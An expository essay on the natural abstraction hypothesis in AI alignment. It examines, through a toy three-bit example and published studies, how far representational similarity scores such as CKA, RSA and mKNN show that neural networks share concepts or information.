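# What representational similarity scores show about the natural abstraction hypothesis

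## What the hypothesis claims and what a similarity score measures

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that the environment supports low-dimensional summaries, short lists of numbers that can stand in for an enormous amount of physical detail, and that a wide variety of learners will converge on the same ones. John Wentworth set it out in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021) to help with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. People want things that involve trees, cars and other people, and nobody can specify a tree particle by particle. If AI systems reliably form the same concept of a tree that people have, a designer can point to that concept inside the system. Otherwise, the designer first has to translate between the system's concepts and people's.

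Researchers who compare trained neural networks have repeatedly reported that networks with different designs and training data represent the same inputs in similar ways. They measure this with similarity scores, single numbers that summarise how alike two networks' internal activity is on a fixed list of inputs. People who work on the natural abstraction hypothesis cite these results as evidence for it. How much the results support the hypothesis depends on what it claims and what the scores measure, which differ more than the shared use of the word "convergence" suggests.

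### Three claims

Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three sub-claims. Abstractability is the claim about physics that, for most systems, the information that matters far away from the system fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. A gear contains a vast number of atoms, but someone predicting the rest of the gearbox needs only one number, the gear's angle of rotation. Balls bouncing elastically in a box are another example. Their motion is chaotic, so small uncertainties about their positions and velocities grow until an observer knows nothing about either. Anyone outside the box can then use only the few quantities that stay fixed, which are the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box.

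Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that many kinds of cognitive architecture will learn and use roughly the same summaries.

Wentworth treats abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims. He treats convergence as a more mathematical one, to be addressed with theorems, and uses experiments to show which theorems are worth proving. He proposed an experiment for each sub-claim. For abstractability, the experimenter would simulate a realistic system in low-level detail and compute whether the information available at a distance is low-dimensional. For human-compatibility, they would check whether the same computation yields things a person would recognise. For convergence, they would train a predictor or an agent in a simulated environment whose abstractions they already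 know, then look for those abstractions inside the trained system. In all three experiments, the experimenter obtains the environment's summaries independently of any learner. A comparison of two networks provides no such independent reference, because it relates the learners only to each other and not to the environment.

The sub-claims need separating because one can be true while another is false. Two networks might agree because engineers trained them on overlapping data with similar objectives, and their agreement would then be little evidence about whether the world contains a summary to find. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a long critical review of Wentworth's programme, also separates the hypothesis that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from what it calls the Redundant Information Hypothesis, a particular mathematical description of those abstractions. Learners could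 converge even if that description is wrong, so a high similarity score is at best evidence of convergence, and the description has to be tested some other way.

### Redundancy, mediation and natural latents

The current form of the mathematics comes from *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025). Wentworth and Lorell start with an environment divided into parts, X₁ and X₂ in the simplest case, which they usually picture as separated in space or time. They then consider latent variables, which a modeller uses to explain the observations but does not observe directly. A latent Λ is natural over the parts if it meets two conditions.

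The redundancy condition requires that each part alone be enough to determine Λ. In symbols, there are functions f₁ and f₂ with

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which a viewer can work out from any small patch of the bicycle's frame. Real cases are rarely exact, so Wentworth and Lorell also allow an error ε. The conditional entropy H(Λ | Xᵢ) must be no more than ε for every part i. This entropy is the average number of bits about Λ still missing for someone who knows part i.

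The mediation condition requires that the parts be independent of one another for anyone who knows Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

Many rolls of a die with an unknown bias satisfy this condition. Early rolls help predict later ones only because they reveal information about the bias, so they don't help someone who already knows it. This condition also has an approximate version, in which the true distribution may differ from the factorised one by a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure, in bits, of how far one probability distribution is from another) of at most ε.

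Temperature is the standard example of a latent that meets both conditions. Consider a gas at equilibrium in a closed container, divided into chunks that are tiny by everyday standards but still contain many molecules. Temperature satisfies redundancy because a measurement on any one chunk gives a very precise estimate of it, and the estimates are nearly the same for every chunk. It satisfies mediation because molecular chaos scrambles everything else, so once the temperature is known, the exact state of one chunk gives no information about the exact state of another some distance away. The online version of *Natural Latents* notes that the fit is only approximate, because estimates from different chunks agree closely but not perfectly, and chunks that are too close together remain correlated.

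Each condition is easy to satisfy alone. A constant satisfies redundancy, since any part determines it, but it explains none of the correlation between the parts. X₁ itself satisfies mediation, because once X₁ is known, X₂ can add no information about it, but using X₁ this way doesn't summarise anything. In many environments, no variable satisfies both conditions. Suppose the parts are two bits that agree three times in four. Every combination of values sometimes occurs, so the only quantity that each bit determines exactly on its own is a constant. A constant leaves the correlation between the bits unexplained, so this environment has no exact natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell give the general rule that an exact natural latent exists precisely when the parts are independent given the value of some deterministic constraint that links them.

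Such variables are attractive for alignment because of a theorem that if two agents predict the same observations and both explain the dependence between the parts, a natural latent in one agent's model is a function of the latents in the other's. For the comparison with similarity scores, a useful consequence is that two variables natural over the same parts determine each other. Temperature in Celsius and temperature in Fahrenheit therefore count as the same latent, and so would temperature cubed. The definition concerns which variables determine which, regardless of the scale or spacing of their values.

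### From similar scores to common concepts

Wentworth and Lorell open with a puzzle they trace to the philosopher W. V. Quine. Two models can make exactly the same predictions using quite different internal variables, so predictive success doesn't seem to force their concepts to match. In practice, they observe, concepts match all the time. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which they could hardly do if they had not already picked out the things the words were likely to mean. Neural networks contain a good deal of interpretable structure. As evidence of agreement among AI systems, Wentworth and Lorell cite the success of grafting and merging separately trained networks. They also cite *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which compared vision and language models with a similarity score and found that the scores rose with the models'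 competence. They write that these results together suggest that modern networks "largely converge on common internal representations".

The link also appears in an online directory of alignment research, whose page *Natural abstractions* lists the paper by Huh and colleagues among the outputs of the natural abstractions agenda.

Wentworth and Lorell's theorems concern variables over X₁ and X₂. They don't involve activations, test inputs or similarity scores, so the theorems and the cited evidence don't support each other. Wentworth and Lorell cite that evidence as motivation, in a background section, and their proofs don't depend on it. But the natural abstraction hypothesis is a claim about actual learners, so it needs empirical evidence. Using a similarity score as that evidence means inferring a shared internal variable from a number computed on two sets of activations, and then inferring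 that this variable is special because of how parts of the environment relate.

Huh and colleagues draw a different conclusion from their own results. They hypothesise that networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", by which they mean a representation of the joint distribution over the events that generate the data. A natural latent is only a small part that remains after most of the information is discarded. The mathematics Huh and colleagues use assumes that each way of observing the world is one-to-one, so an image or a sentence retains everything about the event behind it. In that idealised world, the complete event satisfies the definitions of redundancy and mediation, since every observation determines it and no correlation between observations remains once it is known. The complete event is therefore an exact natural latent, but it is no smaller than the observations.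 They acknowledge that their argument holds strictly only in the one-to-one case, and that real images and sentences each lack things the other has. The idea of a summary starts to matter when each observation contains such private detail.

*Reality and Practice* (2026) raises a different objection to the Platonic reading. It accepts the empirical findings and the mathematics but argues that the philosophical framing does not follow from them, because the comparison is purely relational, comparing one network's similarities among inputs with another's. The strength of this objection depends on the scores themselves.

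### Three scores

A representation here is the activations of one layer of a network, with one vector for each stimulus. The stimulus set is the fixed list of inputs on which a researcher compares two representations. With n stimuli and a layer of p units, the activations form a table X with n rows and p columns. A second network's activations form a table Y with n rows and perhaps a different number of columns. The columns have no natural pairing, since unit 12 in one network doesn't correspond to unit 12 in the other, so a researcher can't compare the tables by subtracting one from the other.

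Neuroscientists met this obstacle first, because a computer model's units do not correspond to the channels of a brain scanner. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed a way around it in *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA, 2008). As Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe the method in *Representational geometry* (2013), researchers first record a system's pattern of activity for each stimulus. They then compute how dissimilar the patterns are for every pair of stimuli, commonly as one minus their correlation, and put the results in a table. Finally, they make the same table for the other system and correlate the two, often by rank. Both tables have the stimuli as rows and columns, so they can be compared even when the systems' units do not correspond. With eight stimuli, there are 28 pairs to correlate. If the correlation is by rank, the score is 1 when both systems order all the pairs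 the same way from most to least alike.

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, follows the same plan with similarities in place of dissimilarities. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing networks. First subtract from each column its mean, so that every unit averages zero over the stimulus set. Then, in the common linear version,

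CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The entries of XᵀY are proportional to the covariances between each unit of one network and each unit of the other, so the numerator adds up every squared covariance between the two layers. Kornblith and colleagues point out that this equals the result of multiplying the two tables of stimulus-by-stimulus inner products entry by entry and summing. That identity is what makes CKA a comparison of geometry: it is high when pairs of stimuli with a large inner product in one network also have a large one in the other. It runs from 0 to 1.

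CKA doesn't change when either representation is rotated or multiplied by a single number, but it does change when some directions are stretched more than others. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity because they observed that networks trained from different random starting points share their large directions of variation, and they argued that a similarity score should reflect this. They also proved that a score invariant to every invertible linear transformation gives the same value to any two full-rank representations once a layer has at least as many units as there are stimuli, which is common in large networks. They stated that the quantity underlying CKA "is not an estimator of mutual information".

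Huh and colleagues used a third score, the mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, or mKNN. For each stimulus i, list its k nearest neighbours in the first representation, N_X(i), and in the second, N_Y(i). The score is the average share they have in common:

mKNN(X, Y) = (1/n) · Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

Huh and colleagues preferred mKNN to CKA because in their first attempts CKA showed only a very weak trend of alignment, even between models of the same kind. They judged CKA too strict for their purpose, since it may hardly matter whether two networks agree on exactly how dissimilar an orange and Bill Gates are. mKNN compares only which stimuli are among each stimulus's k nearest neighbours. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that for n stimuli, two unrelated representations still overlap by k/(n−1) on average, which is about 0.01 for the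 ten neighbours and roughly one thousand stimuli that Huh and colleagues used.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) observes that mKNN does not constrain the distances to nearest neighbours, while the idealised analysis by Huh and colleagues implies that the distances themselves agree. The score that showed the clearest trend therefore tests only part of what their theory predicts.

All three scores describe geometry, which Kriegeskorte and Kievit distinguish from the information present, since an observer can tell two classes of stimuli apart under many different arrangements of the points. Kriegeskorte and Kievit still think the arrangement matters, because it affects what later stages of processing can easily group or separate. That is a good reason to study geometry, but it doesn't justify inferring from the geometry what information is present.

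### A world of three bits

A very small environment shows how far the definitions can differ. Let s, u₁ and u₂ be independent fair bits, each equal to +1 or −1, and let the environment have two parts, X₁ = (s, u₁) and X₂ = (s, u₂). X₁ and X₂ could be two photographs of a garden, taken at the same moment in opposite directions. Both show whether the day is sunny (s). The one facing east shows whether there is a cat (u₁), and the one facing west shows whether there is a bicycle (u₂).

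Here s is an exact natural latent. Either photograph alone is enough to tell whether the day is sunny, and once that is known, the cat gives no information about the bicycle. The cat fails the redundancy condition because the western photograph contains no trace of it.

Now let two networks receive both photographs, and let the stimulus set be all eight combinations of the three bits. Suppose each representation is a weighted list of bits. The list (3s, u₁), for instance, stands for a layer of two units, one swinging between +3 and −3 with the weather and the other between +1 and −1 with the cat. Write a for the weights in one network and b for those in the other, with zero for a bit that is absent. Over the eight stimuli each bit averages zero and different bits are uncorrelated, so XᵀY has nothing in it except one entry of 8ab for each bit that both networks encode. Squaring and adding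 gives 64 Σa²b² in the numerator. The denominator is 64 √(Σa⁴ · Σb⁴), the 64s cancel, and

CKA = Σa²b² / √(Σa⁴ · Σb⁴).

Since a² is the variance that a bit contributes, the score is the cosine of the angle between two lists of variances. Its formula doesn't include the division of the world into X₁ and X₂ or anything that distinguishes s from u₁, so swapping s and u₁ in both networks leaves the score unchanged.

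Two networks that encode only the cat both have the representation (u₁), so their CKA is 1, the highest possible score. Yet neither network carries any information about s, the only variable in this world that qualifies as a natural abstraction. The networks may match because their engineers trained both to find cats. Two networks that encoded only the weather would also score 1, so a researcher cannot tell from the score which of these situations they have found.

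If instead one network received only the eastern photograph and the other only the western, their private bits would contribute nothing to the numerator, and any score above zero on the full stimulus set would require both networks to carry s. This is why comparing a model of images with a model of text gives better evidence than comparing two models of images. The size of the score would still be a poor guide to how well the networks represent the weather. Networks with (s, u₁) and (s, u₂) would score 0.5, while networks with (s, 3u₁) and (s, 3u₂) would score 1/82, or about 0.01, even though all four represent the weather perfectly.

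Suppose again that both networks receive everything, but one encodes (3s, u₁) and the other (s, 3u₁). The numerator is 9·1 + 1·9 = 18, each sum of fourth powers is 81 + 1 = 82, and CKA is 18/82, or about 0.22. Yet both layers contain the same information, since a linear readout (a weighted sum of activations) can recover the weather and the cat from either one. The layers differ only in which bit has the larger scale. Under the definition of a natural latent, that difference matters no more than the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but it lowers CKA from 1 to 0.22. A researcher who took this score as a sign that the networks had formed different concepts would be wrong.

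A non-linear code also causes this problem. A network that stores the product s·u₁ alongside u₁ still determines the weather, since multiplying its two units gives s. But no weighted sum of the units recovers s, because s is uncorrelated with both. This network scores 0.5 when compared with (s, u₁).

The opposite error is also easy to produce. Suppose one network encodes (3u₁, s) and the other encodes only (3u₁). The shared bit contributes 81 to the numerator and the denominator is √(82 · 81), so CKA is about 0.994, which would ordinarily be read as near-perfect agreement. Yet only the first network encodes the natural latent s, from which the weather can be read without error. Lacking s lowers the score by only 0.006 because s has much less variance than the cat feature 3u₁. Variance in a layer doesn't measure a feature's importance, either to the environment or to the network's later computation.

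Next, suppose both networks have exactly the same representation, (s, u₁), but one network's output reads s and the other's reads u₁. CKA and every other sensible score of this layer are 1 because the representations are identical, yet the outputs agree on only half of the stimuli. If an experimenter reversed the unit for the weather in both networks, only one output would flip. The convergence claim, in Wentworth's wording, is that different architectures "learn and use" the same summaries, but comparing this layer tests only whether they learn them. Comparing the two output layers would reveal the disagreement, with a CKA of 0. However, as Gröger and colleagues note, researchers often compare all pairs of layers and report the highest score, which here would be 1.

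The last pair shows how much CKA depends on the choice of stimuli. One network encodes only the weather and the other only the cat, and their CKA over all eight stimuli is 0. If we keep only the four stimuli in which s and u₁ agree, the two columns of activations become identical and CKA is 1, although neither network has changed. A photographer could produce such a set by photographing the cat only on sunny days and the empty garden only on dull ones. For two single-unit representations, CKA is the square of their correlation, so a stimulus set with balanced bits that agree nine times in ten gives 0.64.

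The problem is deeper than a badly chosen test set. If the cat always came out exactly when the sun did, the western photograph would reveal whether the sun was out, and therefore whether the cat was. The cat would then meet the redundancy condition, and s and u₁ would be the same natural latent under two names. Whether a variable is natural thus depends on the distribution of the environment, while a score depends on the distribution of the stimulus set. Large collections of photographs are full of pairings like the cat and the sun, and a researcher cannot tell from the score alone which of them hold in the world at large.

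These results might be specific to CKA, so the table gives RSA and mKNN scores for the same pairs. RSA uses Euclidean distances and a rank correlation. mKNN uses three neighbours, except in the last row, where it uses one because there are only four stimuli.

| Network A | Network B | Stimuli | CKA | RSA | mKNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | u₁ | all eight | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3s, u₁ | s, 3u₁ | all eight | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
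| 3u₁, s | 3u₁ | all eight | 0.994 | 0.89 | 1 |
| s, u₁ (output reads s) | s, u₁ (output reads u₁) | all eight | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| s | u₁ | all eight | 0 | −0.17 | 0.33 |
| s | u₁ | the four where s = u₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The scores differ considerably. RSA gives a much higher score than CKA to the pair with the same information at different scales, because ranks compress large distances. It is also somewhat more sensitive to the absence of s in the third row. (The slightly negative value in the fifth row is due to having so few stimuli.) The absence of s has no effect on the mKNN score, because the unit for the cat dominates both layers. Each stimulus therefore has the same three neighbours in both layers, the other three stimuli with the same value of u₁, and the overlap is complete.

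The neighbour score also depends on k, the number of neighbours compared. For the pair (3s, u₁) and (s, 3u₁), chance overlap at three neighbours is 3/7, or 0.43, so the 0.33 in the table is below chance. At one neighbour the overlap is perfect, because each stimulus's nearest neighbour in both networks is the one that differs only in the bicycle, which neither network encodes.

None of this shows that real networks behave like any row of the table. Trained networks have thousands of units, and training makes some arrangements more likely than others, so several of these cases may be rare in practice. Experiments are needed to find out, because the similarity score alone can't show how common they are.

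Four questions, then, need separate answers whenever two networks look alike:

- Same geometry: do the two networks arrange the stimuli in the same way?
- Same information: can an observer recover from one network's activations whatever the other's determine?
- Redundant in the environment: can an observer recover the content that the networks share from each of several separate parts of the world?
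- Same use: does changing that content change both networks' later computation and output in the same way?

CKA, RSA and mKNN compare the geometry of learners' representations on one stimulus set at a time. The convergence claim requires that learners share information about the environment's summaries, that this information be redundant across the environment's parts, and that the learners use it. It does not require their representations to share a geometry.

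## What a high score says about shared information

Linear CKA is defined as a comparison of the geometry of two networks' representations. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) proves that it also measures exactly how closely predictions made from the two networks agree, averaged over a very wide range of prediction targets. A high score is therefore evidence that the networks share information. How much this supports the natural abstraction hypothesis depends on the averaging, because the hypothesis concerns a few particular variables.

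### CKA as an average over questions

X and Y are again the centred activation tables for n stimuli. A target z is a list of n numbers, one per stimulus, that the observer wants to predict. For example, z might be +1 for every sunny photograph and −1 for every dull one. The observer predicts the target with a linear readout Xw, where w holds one weight for each unit.

Harvey and colleagues choose the weights that maximise

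(1/n) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀG(X)w.

The first term rewards predictions that line up with the target. The second is a penalty, and the matrix G(X) determines what it penalises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weights:

w = (1/n) G(X)⁻¹Xᵀz.

The observer then finds weights v for the second network in the same way, using Y and the same target. The inner product of the two lists of predictions measures how well they agree, and substituting the weights gives

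(Xw)ᵀ(Yv) = zᵀK_X K_Y z, where K_X = (1/n) X G(X)⁻¹Xᵀ

and K_Y has the same form. K_X and K_Y are tables of similarities between stimuli, so comparing predictions has turned into comparing geometries.

That covers one target. To cover many, let z vary at random, with entries that have unit variance and are uncorrelated with one another. The average of zzᵀ is then the identity matrix, and the average agreement is Tr(K_X K_Y), which multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the results. Finally, let the penalty fall only on the size of the weights, so that G(X) is a constant times the identity. Each table is then proportional to XXᵀ or YYᵀ. Dividing by the square root of the product of each network's average agreement with itself gives

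Tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖) = CKA(X, Y).

In the garden with three bits, suppose the observer picks z at random from eight patterns: the weather, the cat, the bicycle, the three products of two of these, the product of all three, and a constant. These satisfy the condition on z, so CKA can be computed by averaging over them. Compare the network (3u₁, s) with the network (3u₁), taking the constant in the penalty to be 1. When z is the cat, both readouts predict 9u₁, and the inner product of their predictions over eight stimuli is 9 · 9 · 8 = 648. When z is the weather, the first readout predicts s and the second predicts zero, so the inner product is zero. It is also zero for the other six patterns, so the average is 648/8 = 81. The first network's average agreement with itself is (648 + 8)/8 = 82 and the second's is 81, so CKA is 81/√(82 · 81) ≈ 0.994, as before.

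The second network's failure on the weather question barely affects the score because of the penalty. When large weights are penalized, a readout can produce large predictions only from units whose activations vary widely. The weights behind CKA are the covariances between each unit and the target, not the weights that would predict the target most accurately.

Penalising the size of the predictions instead of the weights removes this dependence on scale. The readout then becomes ordinary least-squares regression, and the normalised average becomes a score from canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds the weighted sums of units in one network that correlate best with weighted sums in the other, and the score averages the squared correlations. The pair (3s, u₁) and (s, 3u₁), which had a CKA of 0.22, now scores 1, and the pair that had 0.994 drops to 0.71. Both changes are improvements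 if the aim is to find what information the networks share.

However, CCA gives a faint direction of variation, which may be only noise, the same influence as a dominant one. If each network has n − 1 linearly independent units on n inputs, least squares can fit any centred target perfectly, even a list of coin tosses, so every pair of such networks scores 1. This restates, in terms of a linear readout, the limitation that Kornblith and colleagues proved.

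### What the average can hide

One could look for the target on which the two readouts agree most, or least, instead of averaging over targets. Harvey and colleagues show that for targets of unit length, these best and worst cases are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of ½(K_X K_Y + K_Y K_X). Neither helps much here, because a high best case requires only one strongly represented feature in common, and the worst case can never be above zero. This limit on the worst case arises because one possible target has the same value for every stimulus, and a readout from centred activations predicts zero for it. The analyst has to restrict the targets to guarantee anything useful about the worst case.

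The targets behind CKA have uncorrelated entries, so a target's value for one photograph does not help predict its value for another, even if the two photographs are nearly identical. Most such targets are arbitrary labellings that nobody would care about. Harvey and colleagues sketch an alternative in which the analyst draws smoother targets, with similar values for similar inputs. The general formula for the average agreement is then Tr(K_X K_z K_Y), where K_z is the average of zzᵀ.

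The analyst can also put a single named variable into K_z. Harvey and colleagues suggest that fixed targets could be useful for testing specific hypotheses, and the natural abstraction hypothesis suits this well because it makes claims about specific variables. In the garden, using the weather as the target reverses both of CKA's misleading results. The predictions from networks (3s, u₁) and (s, 3u₁) agree perfectly once each is rescaled, while (3u₁) gives no prediction. The analyst still has to check the predictions against the actual weather. If the cat is out on nine sunny days in ten and on one dull day in ten, two networks that encode only the cat will agree perfectly about the weather, but both will be wrong a tenth of the time.

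Researchers rarely name a target, so it matters how often a high average hides a failure. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) measured how much information a real network can lose before a similarity score changes detectably. They took the last layer of BERT, an early language model, and deleted its principal components (its uncorrelated directions of variation) one at a time, starting with the smallest. They counted a change as detectable if it exceeded the difference between copies of BERT trained from different random starting points.

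| Score | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Accuracy of a linear readout at that point |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Weighted form of CCA | about 55% | 75% |

The readout had to tell positive sentences from negative ones. Its accuracy started at 80%, compared with 50% for guessing, and more than half of that advantage had gone before CKA showed anything unusual. The weighted form of CCA did best on this test but failed another. It rated the seventh layers of two BERTs that differed only in their random starting points as less similar than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same BERT. Procrustes distance is the gap that remains after rotating one set of points onto the other. Harvey and colleagues prove that a small Procrustes distance, after suitable normalisation, guarantees that the average disagreement between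 readouts is small. Small average disagreement guarantees a small Procrustes distance only when the difference between the two similarity tables is concentrated in a few dimensions.

More recently, *Geometric Stability* (2026) confirmed that CKA depends little on small components. A representation reduced to its 300 largest components had a CKA with the original of 0.972 for a vision model and 0.993 for a language model.

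Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, started with random noise and adjusted it to raise its similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains, checking along the way what a linear readout could recover from it. In one data set, the monkeys had to attend to either colour or motion. Even when the adjusted noise had a CKA close to 1 with those recordings, it revealed less than they did about which of the two the monkey was attending to. No score could serve as a general pass mark, because the score at which the adjusted noise carried most of the relevant information ranged from under 0.5 to almost 1 on a single data set, depending on the measure.

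Deleting components and sculpting noise show what a score permits. They don't show that training produces networks in which important variables have little variance.

### Features that networks compute equally well

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested this directly. They trained networks to compute several independent features of each input and give each one as a separate output, so every feature was used in the same way once computed. In the simplest experiment, a four-layer feed-forward network received 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The remaining digits were irrelevant.

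The trained networks output both features perfectly on inputs they had never seen. Lampinen and colleagues then measured the share of variance each feature explained in the activations of the last layer before the outputs. A follow-up, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), gives the shares as over 50% for the easy feature and around 5% for the hard one. If we put those shares into the CKA formula for the garden and ignore the remaining variance, a network that computes both features scores 0.995 against a network that computes only the easy one.

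The network relied on both features, even though the hard one accounted for little of the variance in its activations. Lampinen and colleagues computed the average difference between the activations with a feature present and absent, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. Changing the activations along the easy feature's direction flipped all the network's answers about that feature and none about the hard one. Changing them along the hard feature's direction flipped all the answers about the hard feature and, unless the change was extremely large, none about the easy one. Flipping the answers about the hard feature also took a much smaller change. But when they kept only the two largest principal components of the activations, the network's answers about the easy feature were still perfect, while those about the hard one were at chance.

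Part of the gap in variance between easy and hard features comes from the order of learning. Networks learn the easy feature first, and its share of the variance keeps growing long after they have learned it, especially while they are learning the hard one. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The rest of the gap arises because a hard feature can be computed in several ways. For example, "exactly one of A and B" can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and the two methods produce different intermediate patterns. When Lampinen and colleagues counted every pattern over the four relevant digits and also trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared. Features present in 10% of the training examples also accounted for less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them.

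These differences distort comparisons between networks. In the follow-up, networks trained on both features looked very similar under RSA to networks trained only on the easy one, and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Even networks trained on the same hard feature didn't look particularly similar to each other. In the 2024 experiments, two networks that both computed odd-or-even sums could look less similar to each other than to a network computing only simple features. Cosine distance, which is less obviously tied to variance, gave similar results. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026), a mathematical analysis of deep linear networks, finds that RSA tracks function reliably only when something forces each function to have a single geometry.

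Lampinen and colleagues are sympathetic to the objection that these are not biases, since the features do differ in difficulty and the amount of variance has consequences, such as how large a disturbance it takes to change an answer. Their concern is that we can't infer importance from variance, whatever we call the pattern. They also doubt that a new metric would solve the problem, because a score that ignored variance would count noise as heavily as signal. In their simple network, for example, all but two dimensions of the layer must be irrelevant to its outputs.

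The pattern has exceptions. When trained fully with the common optimiser Adam and moderate dropout (randomly silencing units during training), networks represented the hard feature slightly more strongly than the easy one. Most of these networks were also small and trained on artificial tasks, although Lampinen and colleagues cite concurrent work on image classifiers with broadly compatible results.

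The follow-up offers two explanations for why networks so often look alike. Networks may be converging mainly on the easiest features, which dominate every representation whether or not they matter most. The more optimistic explanation is that there may be constraints on which representations learning systems arrive at. For the natural abstraction hypothesis, these explanations can overlap, since a feature can be easy to learn precisely because it is redundant in the environment. In one of the 2024 experiments, image networks had to identify an object's colour, texture and shape. Colour was the easiest because a single pixel is enough to determine it. This fits the redundancy condition and is very close to Wentworth and Lorell's example of the bicycle frame.

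Ordinary convolutional networks did give colour the most variance. But residual networks, which add shortcut connections between layers, gave the most to shape, although colour was still the easiest feature for them to learn. Both kinds of network output all three features. Much like (3s, u₁) and (s, 3u₁), they represented the same features with different variances, so a low score between them would reflect the shortcut connections more than whether either had learned the redundant variable. High variance is therefore a poor way to identify natural abstractions, even if redundancy sometimes produces it.

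### Why mutual information is not a simple replacement

If scale is the problem, an obvious remedy is mutual information, the average number of bits that one variable gives about another. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) explains that mutual information doesn't change when an invertible function recodes either variable, so it doesn't depend on scale. It therefore seems well suited to natural latents, which also don't change when a temperature is converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

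It works well in the garden example. The networks (s, u₁) and (s, u₂) share exactly one bit, the weather, and multiplying any unit by three makes no difference. But it works because each of these networks completely discards part of its input, which real networks seldom do. A layer with thousands of real-valued units will almost never produce exactly the same activations for two different photographs, though the difference may be minute.

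Suppose two deterministic networks each keep n equally likely stimuli distinct. Write A for the first network's activations and B for the second's. A takes n equally likely values, so its entropy H(A) is log₂ n. B identifies the stimulus and the stimulus determines A, so nothing about A remains unknown to someone who has B, and H(A | B) = 0. Therefore

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B) = log₂ n.

With 1,024 photographs, the networks share 10 bits of information. They would still share 10 bits if one of them gave each photograph a random serial number. The result depends on how many photographs the researcher chose, not on anything the networks learned.

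*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) describes the same problem for the mutual information between a network's input and one of its layers. For discrete inputs and strictly increasing activation functions, this equals the entropy of the input for all but a negligible set of weights. In the paper's example, which has 2¹² equally likely inputs, it is 12 bits throughout training. For continuous inputs, it is infinite. Earlier researchers had nevertheless reported that the mutual information fell as networks learned. Goldfeld and colleagues showed that these researchers had rounded the activations into bins, and that the binned quantity measured a geometric property, how tightly inputs of the same class clustered together.

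Goldfeld and colleagues made mutual information meaningful again by adding a small amount of random noise to every unit. The noise makes very fine distinctions unrecoverable, so the mutual information becomes finite and changes with training. It also makes the mutual information depend on scale again, because noise of a fixed size obscures faint features more than strong ones.

### Information that a limited decoder can use

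A better compromise is to limit the decoder. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to a predictive family V, the set of prediction rules that the observer can apply. Its motivating example is an intercepted encrypted message. By Shannon's definition, the message can contain full information about an enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it is nearly useless to anyone else.

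For a representation R and a target z, let H_V(z | R) be the smallest average log loss (the standard penalty for putting a low probability on what actually happens) that any rule in V can achieve when it has R. Let H_V(z) be the smallest loss without R. The usable information is the improvement:

I_V(R → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z | R).

If V contains every possible rule, V-information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear rules with errors of a fixed size, it is proportional to the variance in the target that linear regression explains. Unlike mutual information, V-information isn't symmetric, and computation can increase it. For example, decrypting a message adds no Shannon information but a great deal of information that a reader can use. V-information is also much easier to estimate from a limited sample than mutual information, provided that V is simple enough.

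In the garden, linear rules can extract the full bit about the weather from both (3s, u₁) and (s, 3u₁), because nothing restricts the size of their weights. They extract none of it from the network that stores u₁ and s·u₁. A family of rules that can also multiply two units extracts the full bit from that network too. Both results are correct, and they differ because the second family does part of the computation needed to recover the weather.

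*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses this idea to connect comparisons of representations with comparisons of what networks can do. If two networks are similar with respect to a detailed target, they are also similar with respect to any coarser target computed from it. The most detailed target is the input itself, so two representations from which the input can be reconstructed equally well will match on every question about it. Matching on reconstruction is a much stronger requirement than a high CKA. The argument also requires a decoder that can compute the coarser target from the detailed one. For example, a linear readout recovers u₁ and s·u₁ equally well from the networks (u₁, s·u₁) and (u₁, s·u₁, s), but it recovers the weather s, the product of u₁ and s·u₁, only from the second.

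The analyst therefore has to choose the family V, and a choice that is too broad or too narrow makes the result uninformative. If V contains all functions, two representations related by a one-to-one mapping are equally useful, as *Conditional probing* (2021) notes, which brings back the problem with mutual information. If V is too restricted, it can miss information that the network depends on. The 2025 follow-up by Lampinen and colleagues describes an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, in which a system computes with data that remain encrypted. Every step uses the information, but no simple readout can find it. Such schemes are too slow for many practical uses, which may be one reason learned representations tend to be easier to read.

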